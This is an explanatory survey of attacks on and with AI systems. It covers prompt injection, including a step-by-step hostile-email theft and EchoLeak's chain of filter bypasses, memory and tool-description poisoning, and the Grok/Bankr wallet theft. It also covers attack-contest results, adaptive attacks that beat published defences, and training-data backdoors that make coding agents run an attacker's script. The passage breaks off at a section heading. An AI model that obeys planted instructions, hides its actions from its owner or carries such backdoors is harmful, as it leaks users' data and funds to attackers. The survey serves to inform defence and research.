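# New kinds of attack on and with AI systems, and how wider access changes what attackers do

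## What makes an attack new, and what does "wider access" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are worth attacking because organisations depend on them, and they are useful to attackers because they can write, translate, program and operate other software. Researchers have studied attacks on learning systems since at least the early 2010s, well before today's chatbots. Such attacks became a concern outside the laboratory with the arrival of chatbots, and then of programs that act on their users' behalf.

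In security, a threat actor is a person or group that carries out attacks, such as a criminal gang or a state intelligence service. A threat model is a statement of what a defender wants to protect, from whom, and what that attacker can see and do. Much of the argument over whether AI has changed security is about which part of the threat model has changed.

### From predicting words to taking actions

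A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that produces text, code or commands in response to its input. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Software turns the input into numbers and passes them through each layer in turn to produce an output. The weights are often random at the start of training. The developer runs the model on an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages, adjusting the weights until the model usually predicts the next word well. In an example from Rescorla (2026), *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a trained model given the phrase "four score and seven" is likely to predict "years".

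Developers then turn this word predictor into a usable assistant through fine-tuning, a second, much smaller round of training on example conversations and graded answers. They also use fine-tuning to train the model to refuse certain requests, so the refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. Rescorla puts the cost of the initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, while later adjustments are comparatively cheap. Programmers don't write explicit rules for the finished model's answers, and even its developer cannot reliably predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar input.

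That input usually has several authors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a financial assistant. The developer's standing instructions, or system prompt, tell the model to be helpful and concise. A user asks for a company's net income in a certain quarter. The surrounding software searches stored documents, finds the company's results and adds them to the input. The model receives the words of the developer, the user and an outside party as one continuous text. Markers may show where each section begins, but they are also part of that text.

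Vassilev and colleagues trace many of language models' security problems to this missing separation between instructions and data. They compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form field meant for ordinary text, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Prompt injection is the equivalent attack on language models, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads.

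An agent is a language model that has tools and runs in a loop, so it can take actions as well as answer. In Rescorla's example, a user asks an assistant to book a meeting with Alice and Bob. An ordinary program, called the wrapper, sends the model this request and a list of tools with descriptions. The model outputs a specially structured line that names the tool for checking calendars. The wrapper recognises the structure, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then outputs a call to the tool that creates invitations, which the wrapper also runs. The loop ends when the model writes an ordinary reply to the user, who may not have seen any of the steps in between.

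Each tool comes with a written description, so a developer can give an agent new abilities without retraining the model. One tool may look up a calendar, while another may run any command on the user's computer with the user's permissions. Both chatbots and agents can produce wrong or manipulated output, but an agent's output can delete files or send mail.

Even the meeting assistant's threat model has to include many parties. The company that supplies the model could misuse the user's data. The websites that provided the training text could have contaminated it, and customers could try to get round the model's restrictions. Anyone who sends an email to the user or operates an outside service could supply text that makes the model misbehave. Rescorla describes these parties as mutually suspicious, and misbehaviour by any one of them can undermine the whole system.

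### Target, tool, or both

AI can be the target of an attack. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, cites a case from its own collection in which an attack on a facial recognition system at a foreign tax authority caused losses of more than $77 million. AI can also be the attacker's tool, used against victims who may not own any AI themselves. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a working classification by the British security company Sophos, cites leaked chats from a ransomware group called The Gentlemen. The chats support other signs that the group used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for development.

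Some attacks both target an AI system and use it. Suppose an agent summarises its owner's email, and one message contains text that causes the agent to send the rest of the mailbox to a stranger. The attacker has attacked the model and then used it, with the owner's permissions, to steal the email. Sophos calls AI systems in this position "unwitting accomplices". A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past a model's restrictions, also does both when the user wants the output for an attack on somebody else. Vassilev and colleagues made this aim a separate category, misuse enablement, beside the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its results and extracting private information.

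The distinction matters when reading statistics. As Sophos points out, a 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would mean nothing if the count mixed phishing emails written by a chatbot with coding agents that had installed compromised software. Much existing detection still works against attackers who use AI, but the volume and speed of their attacks are difficult to handle. For attacks on AI, an organisation has to decide which models, data and add-ons to trust and what to permit them to do. An agent that acts against its owner raises both sets of problems, so a classification with only two categories will tend to understate the threat.

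### A test of novelty

One question sorts most cases: what would be left of this attack if AI did not exist?

Some attacks on AI systems work by a new mechanism. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes an image of a stop sign with a few pixels changed in specific ways. A person would still see a stop sign, but a self-driving car's software might classify it as something else. The weakness lies in what the system learned from its training examples, so there is no faulty line of code to repair, as there would be with an ordinary software flaw.

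Some attacks would still be possible without AI, but slower or more expensive. Spear phishing, which means sending a fraudulent message tailored to one person, is the standard example. The attacker has to choose a worthwhile victim, study that person's colleagues and friends, and write a message that sounds like one of them. Generic phishing skips this work and makes money by targeting so many people that a tiny success rate is enough. Brundage and colleagues expected automation to weaken this trade-off between the quality and quantity of attacks. The deception is old, but making it much faster and less expensive can expose people who previously weren't worth an attacker's time.

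In other cases a familiar attack has a new target. An intruder who breaks into an AI company's servers and copies a model's weights is doing what intruders do to any firm with secrets, so Rescorla does not count it as an AI-specific risk. In model extraction, a customer collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. The attacker gains something similar, but the method works only because the target is a model that other models can learn from. Ordinary server security is the defence against the break-in, but to prevent extraction a provider has to recognise suspicious patterns among legitimate questions.

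The test doesn't classify every attack cleanly. When a coding agent installs a compromised software package, the supply-chain attack is an old one, as Sophos says. But nobody pauses to read the release notes, so less time passes between the package's publication and its execution. The mechanism is old, but the attack is faster and also reaches a new asset, the agent itself. Prompt injection clearly descends from SQL injection, but it counts as a new mechanism because it needs a machine that acts on ordinary language.

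Voice cloning is harder to classify. Brundage and colleagues listed it among new threats because most people cannot mimic a voice realistically. But a few people can, and telephone impersonation is an old fraud, so under the stricter test cloning mainly makes an existing attack easier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows for both possibilities by describing AI as changing the risks of misuse in kind and in degree.

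Novelty is also a poor guide to how much an attack matters. Researchers had shown how poisoning a language model could work, but in 2026 Sophos had no evidence that attackers were doing it in practice. Attackers send convincing fraudulent email every day, and it requires no new mechanism.

### The forecast of 2018

The report by Brundage and colleagues is the usual starting point for this subject. Its 26 authors came from universities, AI companies and civil society, and it grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, almost six years before ChatGPT. They considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. They predicted that, without adequate defences, AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats.

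*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* based its predictions on general properties of AI. If a system does a task more cheaply or quickly than a person, and its owner can copy it or give it more computing power, existing attackers can attack more often. More people can also obtain the system, because software and research findings spread easily, often within days or weeks. As attacks become cheaper, more targets become worthwhile. New threats would come from tasks beyond human ability, such as choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm, and from weaknesses in the AI systems that defenders installed. The paper also expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to attribute and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI. It added that people who feel anonymous and distant from their victims may be more willing to do harm.

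The report's headline forecast, that threats would grow, multiply and change shape, is hard to get wrong because it would cover most possible futures. The reasoning behind it could more easily have been wrong, for example if tailoring an attack stayed expensive or if capable systems stayed in a few hands. Several of the report's scenarios are recognisable today, among them the automated discovery of software flaws, chatbots that negotiate with ransomware victims and the copying of a model through repeated queries. The report's list of unresolved weaknesses in AI covered data poisoning, misleading inputs such as the altered stop sign, and flaws in the goals of autonomous systems, but not text that takes over a model when the model reads it. The report also left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run.

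### Three meanings of wider access

"Wider access" to AI may mean any of three developments, each of which changes a different part of the threat model.

Access to AI means how many people can use capable models, and at what price. Brundage and colleagues suggested that, with wider access, a spear phisher might no longer need to speak the victim's language. Open-weight models widen access further because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's monitoring. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the strongest open-weight ones, have historically trailed the leading closed models by around six months to a year. If that lag holds, keeping an attacker off a closed service delays their access to similar capabilities by months.

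Access to a model means how much of one particular system an attacker can reach. An attacker with only a chat window can try different wordings, while one who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. A developer's decision to publish a model or keep it behind an online service therefore determines much of what an attacker can attempt.

Access held by the AI means the data, accounts and tools that a system may use on its owner's behalf. A useful agent often needs passwords, a credit card or the files on a computer, and anyone who takes control of the agent can use them too. An attacker who takes over an assistant that can only read a calendar learns when its owner is busy. If the assistant can also run commands, the attacker may gain control of the whole computer.

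These kinds of access can widen separately. A price cut on a commercial chatbot widens only the first, while publishing a model's weights widens both the first and the second. A company that gives its coding agent an administrator's account widens only the third, possibly without anyone outside noticing. The third can also expose a company to attackers who have very little of the other two. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for an attacker's ability to alter a document or web page that a model will later read. An attacker with this ability may have no account with the model's provider and no capable AI of their own.

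### Three catalogues of attacks

Three reference works supply most of the vocabulary for these attacks. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, AI 100-2 (2025 edition, Vassilev et al.), classifies each attack by the type of system (predictive, such as an image classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot), the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities, access and knowledge. Attacks range from "white-box", in which the attacker knows the whole system including its weights, to "black-box", in which the attacker has minimal knowledge of it.

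MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK, which it maintains, as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques drawn from real-world observations. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general. A tactic is an attacker's immediate purpose, such as gaining a first foothold, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Investigators use ATT&CK to describe different break-ins in the same terms. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) does this for a year of attacks that involved AI.

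MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, as a companion covering attacks on AI-enabled systems. It draws on real incidents and demonstrations by security teams. By Sophos' count, it had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, but that number will soon be out of date. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report a move to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project, many of them involving agents and language models. They also describe a filter for separating emerging threats from mature ones.

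Attacks that use AI fit these catalogues less well. Sophos observes that they are at the edge of ATLAS's scope. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found that ATT&CK had no entries for some of the most autonomous behaviour, such as an AI system directing an intrusion from start to finish. MITRE's October release added techniques that focus on AI or depend on it, and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

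## How can text that an AI system reads turn it against its owner?

Prompt injection and SQL injection have a similar cause, but the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database a command with gaps for input such as a surname. The database treats whatever fills a gap as a plain value, even if it looks like a command. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare in websites. He doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly.

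A database engine processes commands and values differently, but a language model processes all its input text the same way, to predict what comes next. Developers can train a model to prioritize some instructions, label outside text, or scan that text for suspicious phrases. These measures make an injection less likely to work, but none of them enforces a boundary between instructions and other text. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", an old term for a privileged program that a less privileged user tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what a successful one can do.

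Injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, usually to get round the developer's restrictions. It is indirect when a third party puts the text somewhere the model will later read it. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate, without having access to it.

Greshake and colleagues gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In one test, they split the attack in two, putting one instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article and another in text that a particular search query would retrieve. In another, they encoded the instruction so that a person would see gibberish, and the model decoded and followed it. They also placed an instruction inside a picture.

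### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose an assistant can read its owner's mail, search her private files and send messages. The attacker knows her email address and nothing else.

1. The attacker sends an email that is mostly ordinary business text. One passage asks for confidential material to go to an outside address. The message carries no attachment or program code, so a virus scanner has nothing to find.
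2. The next morning the owner asks for a summary of her unread mail. The wrapper fetches the messages and adds their text to the model's input, next to her request.
3. Usually the model writes the summary. Sometimes the hostile passage looks enough like a legitimate instruction that the model outputs a call to the file search instead.
4. The wrapper runs the search, because the assistant has permission to search, and returns the files' contents as more text.
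5. The model outputs a call to the messaging tool, with the contents and the attacker's address filled in. The wrapper runs that too.
6. The model then writes the summary. The owner reads it and sees nothing odd.

The assistant used only permissions that its owner had given it. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, calls the combination behind such thefts the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft. An assistant that cannot read mail from strangers never receives the attacker's instruction, and one that cannot send anything cannot leak the files. An assistant that cannot search the files cannot send them either, although the attacker could ask for the contents of the mailbox instead, which are also private data.

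For most owners, an assistant's ability to send is probably the easiest to restrict, for example by allowing messages only to approved addresses, because an assistant that can't read mail or find files isn't much use. But the designer has to find every way data can leave the system, including those that nobody thinks of as sending. Even if these limits prevent theft, a hostile email could still sabotage the assistant's work by making it leave an important message out of the summary.

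### EchoLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security built a working version of this theft against Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account. Copilot could not send email on its own and Microsoft had put several safeguards around it, but the researchers got past each safeguard.

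The email was worded as a request to its human recipient to get past a classifier that scanned incoming text for prompt injections. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mail and files and adding the relevant passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The email would therefore reach the model when the employee asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve it.

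The instructions then made Copilot write a web address containing the confidential information into its answer. A filter removed outside links from answers but missed a less common way of writing them. Users have to click a link, so the researchers used an image, which the chat window loads automatically. Loading the image sends the address, including the confidential information, to whoever runs the server. A final rule allowed images only from approved sites, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch outside addresses on request. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

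Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI system in production. That claim seems too strong, because the only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, and Willison wrote that he had already seen attacks of this kind in a dozen products.

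Other products have had similar flaws that let data out by different routes. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes one that Miggo Security found in Google's assistant, Gemini. A calendar invitation carried the hostile text. When the user asked an innocent question about the day's meetings, Gemini summarised the private meetings in a new calendar event, which in many companies the attacker could open and read. Google has since fixed the flaw. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers without passing through the victim's computer, so the victim's own security software might have recorded nothing.

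### Memory, shared documents and other agents

An attacker who can add or edit one page in a company's searchable knowledge base can reach everyone whose question resembles that page's contents, whereas an email reaches one person. Retrieval ranks text by relevance, so it can return a hostile page. A poisoned page may sit unread for months before a question retrieves it.

Instructions can also outlast the conversation in which they arrive. Many assistants keep notes on their users and add them to later conversations. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes how the security company Radware got a hostile command stored in ChatGPT's memory through an email or file. The command would then appear in unrelated conversations, and deleting the email would not remove it. OpenAI fixed the problem on 16 December 2025. Researchers still target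 memory, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate teams published within ten days in July 2026.

Attackers can also hide instructions in the written descriptions of an agent's tools. An outsider who writes a tool also writes its description, which enters the model's input before the user has asked for anything. Malicious add-ons are also a supply-chain problem, but this injection is in the description and would work even if the tool's code were harmless.

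Finally, hostile text can spread between AI agents, because agents often read what other agents write. Radware demonstrated that a hijacked assistant could send the text on from its owner's inbox, like a computer worm, and other researchers had demonstrated self-spreading injections in 2024. No worm of this kind seems to have spread among real users so far.

### Injection outside the laboratory

Google and the security company Forcepoint searched the public web for planted instructions and published their results in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises the findings. Google drew on an archive of two to three billion pages a month. Many of the planted instructions were pranks, such as an instruction to write like a bird, or attempts to influence search results. Others were meant to make agents hand over passwords for online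 services or delete the user's files. Forcepoint found one page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. This figure counts attempts and doesn't show how many worked. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated campaign, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. By August, criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

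Companies with no criminal purpose write injections too. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud used prompts to ask AI agents for local data and their operating instructions as part of its measures against abuse, and that it promised to stop.

In 2026, a thief used a message in Morse code to take about $200,000 in tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI. Grok had the wallet because Bankr, a trading service that takes plain-language orders through a bot on the social network X, automatically creates one for every account that deals with the bot. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* describes how the thief posted the message and Grok decoded it, then published the result as a reply. The reply was an order to Bankr's bot to transfer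 funds, and the bot obeyed. Bankr's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned. Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but its developers had not carried the block over to the newest version.

The cause of a second theft is less certain. On 19 May 2026 Bankr said that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. Estimates of the loss start at $170,000. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) quotes Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, who blamed the link between Grok and Bankr's bot and pointed to prompt injection. One victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the wallets' private keys in some other way, which would make it an ordinary theft. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) also includes a post showing that Yu's explanation rested on the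 bot's own account of the incident, and a language model's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence.

Prompt injection has caused a financial loss at least once. The sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of millions that criminals take in ordinary cryptocurrency thefts, and the system involved let text from strangers trigger transfers with almost no safeguards.

### What the attack competitions measured

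Incidents show that injection can work but not how often. For that, researchers have invited the public to attack agents for prizes.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the largest of these contests, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and caused more than 62,000 violations of the organisers' rules. The average success rate was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones, though the organisers calculated these rates differently from the raw share of attempts. For attacks meant to make a model do something forbidden, rather than say it, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. With ten tries from a selected set of attacks, most models failed on nearly every rule.

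Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Each contestant controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment, and had to use it to make the agent do something specific and harmful. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide the action. In one, the agent was checking for urgent mail, and a fake marketing email had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary. Programs checked whether the harmful action took place, and a language model graded the concealment. Contestants did not know which company's model they were attacking.

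Over three weeks, 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or roughly 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes continued at a fairly steady rate, so contestants had not run out of attacks that worked.

More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a difficult science test correlated only weakly with its resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but Gemini's failure rate was nearly double. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are. The few attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model in the contest, while the attacks that beat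 the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. With small changes, one template that told the model it was inside a simulation succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A skilled attacker can therefore reuse an attack on targets they have never studied.

These rates probably overstate the danger of any single hostile email. Contestants saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they needed to cause, which a real attacker would have to guess. But they got only one turn with the agent, and real attackers can send the same message to thousands of people. A 0.5% success rate is also more worrying here than it would be for spam getting past a filter, because one successful attack can empty a mailbox.

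### The newest models, and attackers who adapt

Developers now publish how often prompt injections succeed against their own models, and these rates have fallen. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with results from a test by Gray Swan, the security company behind the contest with 464 participants. The test used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and 0.2% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 5. The table gives the rates after 15 attempts, as reported by The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

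| Model | Attack success after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

In a separate test of agents that use a web browser, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time. When Anthropic added a scanner for incoming text and a second check on risky actions, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

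*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, about one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. OpenAI's test differs from Gray Swan's, so comparing their results doesn't establish which company's model is safer. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, claims that attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against leading models from every provider.

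A low attack success rate in a fixed test may not hold against an adaptive attacker. The test replays attacks written earlier, often against other models, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each attempt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, using methods that included automated search, models trained to write attacks, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

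Two of the 12 defences mark or repeat text so that the model keeps to the user's request. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got past them, but the success rate was above 95% for an attack that adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested only whether a defence could be beaten, so their results don't show what an attack would cost a criminal. But the results make it hard to rely on any defence that has been tested only against a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks come from an existing collection, and someone who spent weeks attacking only Opus 5 might achieve a success rate above 2%.

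### Limiting what an agent can do, whatever it reads

The main alternative is to stop depending on the model's judgement. Willison proposed dividing the work between a privileged model, which receives only the user's request and decides which tools to use, and a quarantined model, which reads the outside text and has no tools. CaMeL, a design from Google and the Swiss university ETH Zürich, turns this idea into a working system.

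In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before any model reads the mail. If the owner wants a summary, the program would fetch the unread messages, pass them to the quarantined model and display the result. The program has no step that searches files or sends anything, and nothing in an email can add one, so the hostile passage may spoil the summary but can't cause a theft.

Some requests require the assistant to send something. If the owner asks it to forward a file to the address in Bob's latest email, an attacker might change that address. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from, and ordinary software checks that record against a policy before each tool call. A policy could forbid sending private files to an address taken from an email. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard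 set of agent tasks with planted injections, and completed a comparable share of the tasks.

The protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL's protection. One searched a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user wanted a summary of the applicants sent to a colleague named Julie. A hostile instruction in the database passed harmlessly through the first agent and the coordinator, because both treated it as data. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user, so it sent the summary to both Julie and the attacker.

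Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond one system. A system passes their test if its sequence of tool calls always follows a plan that comes only from trusted information. If agents can pass what they read to one another in their requests, and at least one tool returns untrusted text, then under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, the whole system fails the test even if every agent in it passes. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On their extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels.

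In tests with five models, the separate channels reduced the number of tasks that agents completed, though the loss shrank as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest. Some of the loss is inherent in the design, because a planner that has not read the mail cannot plan around its contents. It is therefore poorly suited to a request such as "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for". The owner would have to read the message first and say what to do, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

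Simpler limits also make an assistant less useful. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and another programmer, that a model processing text from some party should have only the privileges that party would have. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. After EchoLeak, Microsoft reportedly let companies exclude outside email from Copilot's answers, which blocks that route of attack but also leaves out any useful facts in the email.

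All these designs control what an agent does, but they can't ensure that the information it relies on is true. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes research from July in which the hostile text imitated facts that the agent relied on, such as the author of a comment or the label of a button, and contained no orders. An agent told to apply the project maintainer's fix would apply the attacker's instead, because a forged author line attributed it to the maintainer. The attack got past most defences against injection, which look for injected instructions. Most of the affected products asked the user for approval first, but the browser agent's request mentioned only a click, and the coding agents used the forged facts to justify theirs.

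## How can attackers corrupt the data, models and add-ons an AI system is built from?

Attackers can tamper with the materials that go into an assistant, as well as send it hostile emails while it is working. The developer trains the model on filtered web pages, then fine-tunes it on chosen examples. If the model is open-weight, other people download it, alter it and publish their own versions. Programmers connect the model to a product using free software packages from strangers. The owner may then install add-ons that let the assistant do new tasks.

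Almost anyone can put text on the web where a developer might collect it for training data, but the attacker then has to wait months for a model that may have learned nothing from it. An attacker who tampers with a popular software package usually has to take over a publisher's account first, but can start stealing passwords the same day. This is probably why most work on poisoned training data comes from researchers, while criminals have concentrated on packages and add-ons.

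### Data poisoning and the 250 documents

Data poisoning means adding material to training data to change how the trained model behaves. Much of the research concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay inactive until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the input. For example, if nonsense always follows a strange phrase in a few hundred training documents, a model trained on them learns to produce nonsense after that phrase. It behaves normally on everything else, so a developer who tests it with ordinary questions will find nothing wrong.

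*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random word fragments, or tokens.

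The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one.

Under the old assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training text, larger models would be harder to attack because they train on more text. For the 13-billion-weight model, 0.1% of the training text is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, such as 250, one person could produce them without much trouble. Collecting more text would not protect the developer, and each new website in the collection would be another place to leave a poisoned page.

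A plausible reason for the result is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo the model's learned response to the trigger. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned examples by clean text.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where outside contractors often supply the examples and an attacker might use them to supply poisoned ones. They trained an open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the backdoor.

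The number of poisoned examples needed is less constant in other experiments. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), poisoned examples taught models to respond in German to "Michael" without changing their responses to other prompts. One model learned this backdoor from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. Models process training examples in batches and adjust their weights after each batch. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. But the backdoor was also weaker when poisoned examples made up too large a share of the training set, so some clean data helped the attacker.

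### From nonsense to a harmful command

Souly and colleagues trained models to write nonsense after a phrase nobody types. This behaviour poses little threat, but they chose it partly because they could measure it straight after the initial training. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related test, they used a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

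In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poisoned text was meant to plant a backdoor that would make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so the same backdoor could later deliver a different attack.

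One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could already exist on a target company's computers, so the attacker would not need to send the agent anything. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. On a single try, the rate was about 51%. A rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked at least once in 32 tries on only 10.5% of requests.

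The form of the documents mattered even more than the trigger. Sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command produced a rate of 3.2% with the file-path trigger. Ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a routine repair that mentioned the command as the normal step for that path, produced the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns such a statement as a fact, which later fine-tuning doesn't contradict, whereas sample conversations teach it a way of replying, which clean conversations can overwrite. Ordinary prose is also harder for a filter to recognise as an attack.

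But 0.1% of this training text was about half a million documents. The attack failed completely in every run with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of requests in a single run. With 50,000 documents and the same string, the three models issued it on 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests, from smallest to largest, in single runs. These results don't fit an attack that needs either a fixed number or a fixed percentage of documents. So the 250-document result is good evidence that a simple backdoor doesn't get harder to plant as models grow, but not that 250 web pages could take over a coding agent.

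### Getting the documents into a training set

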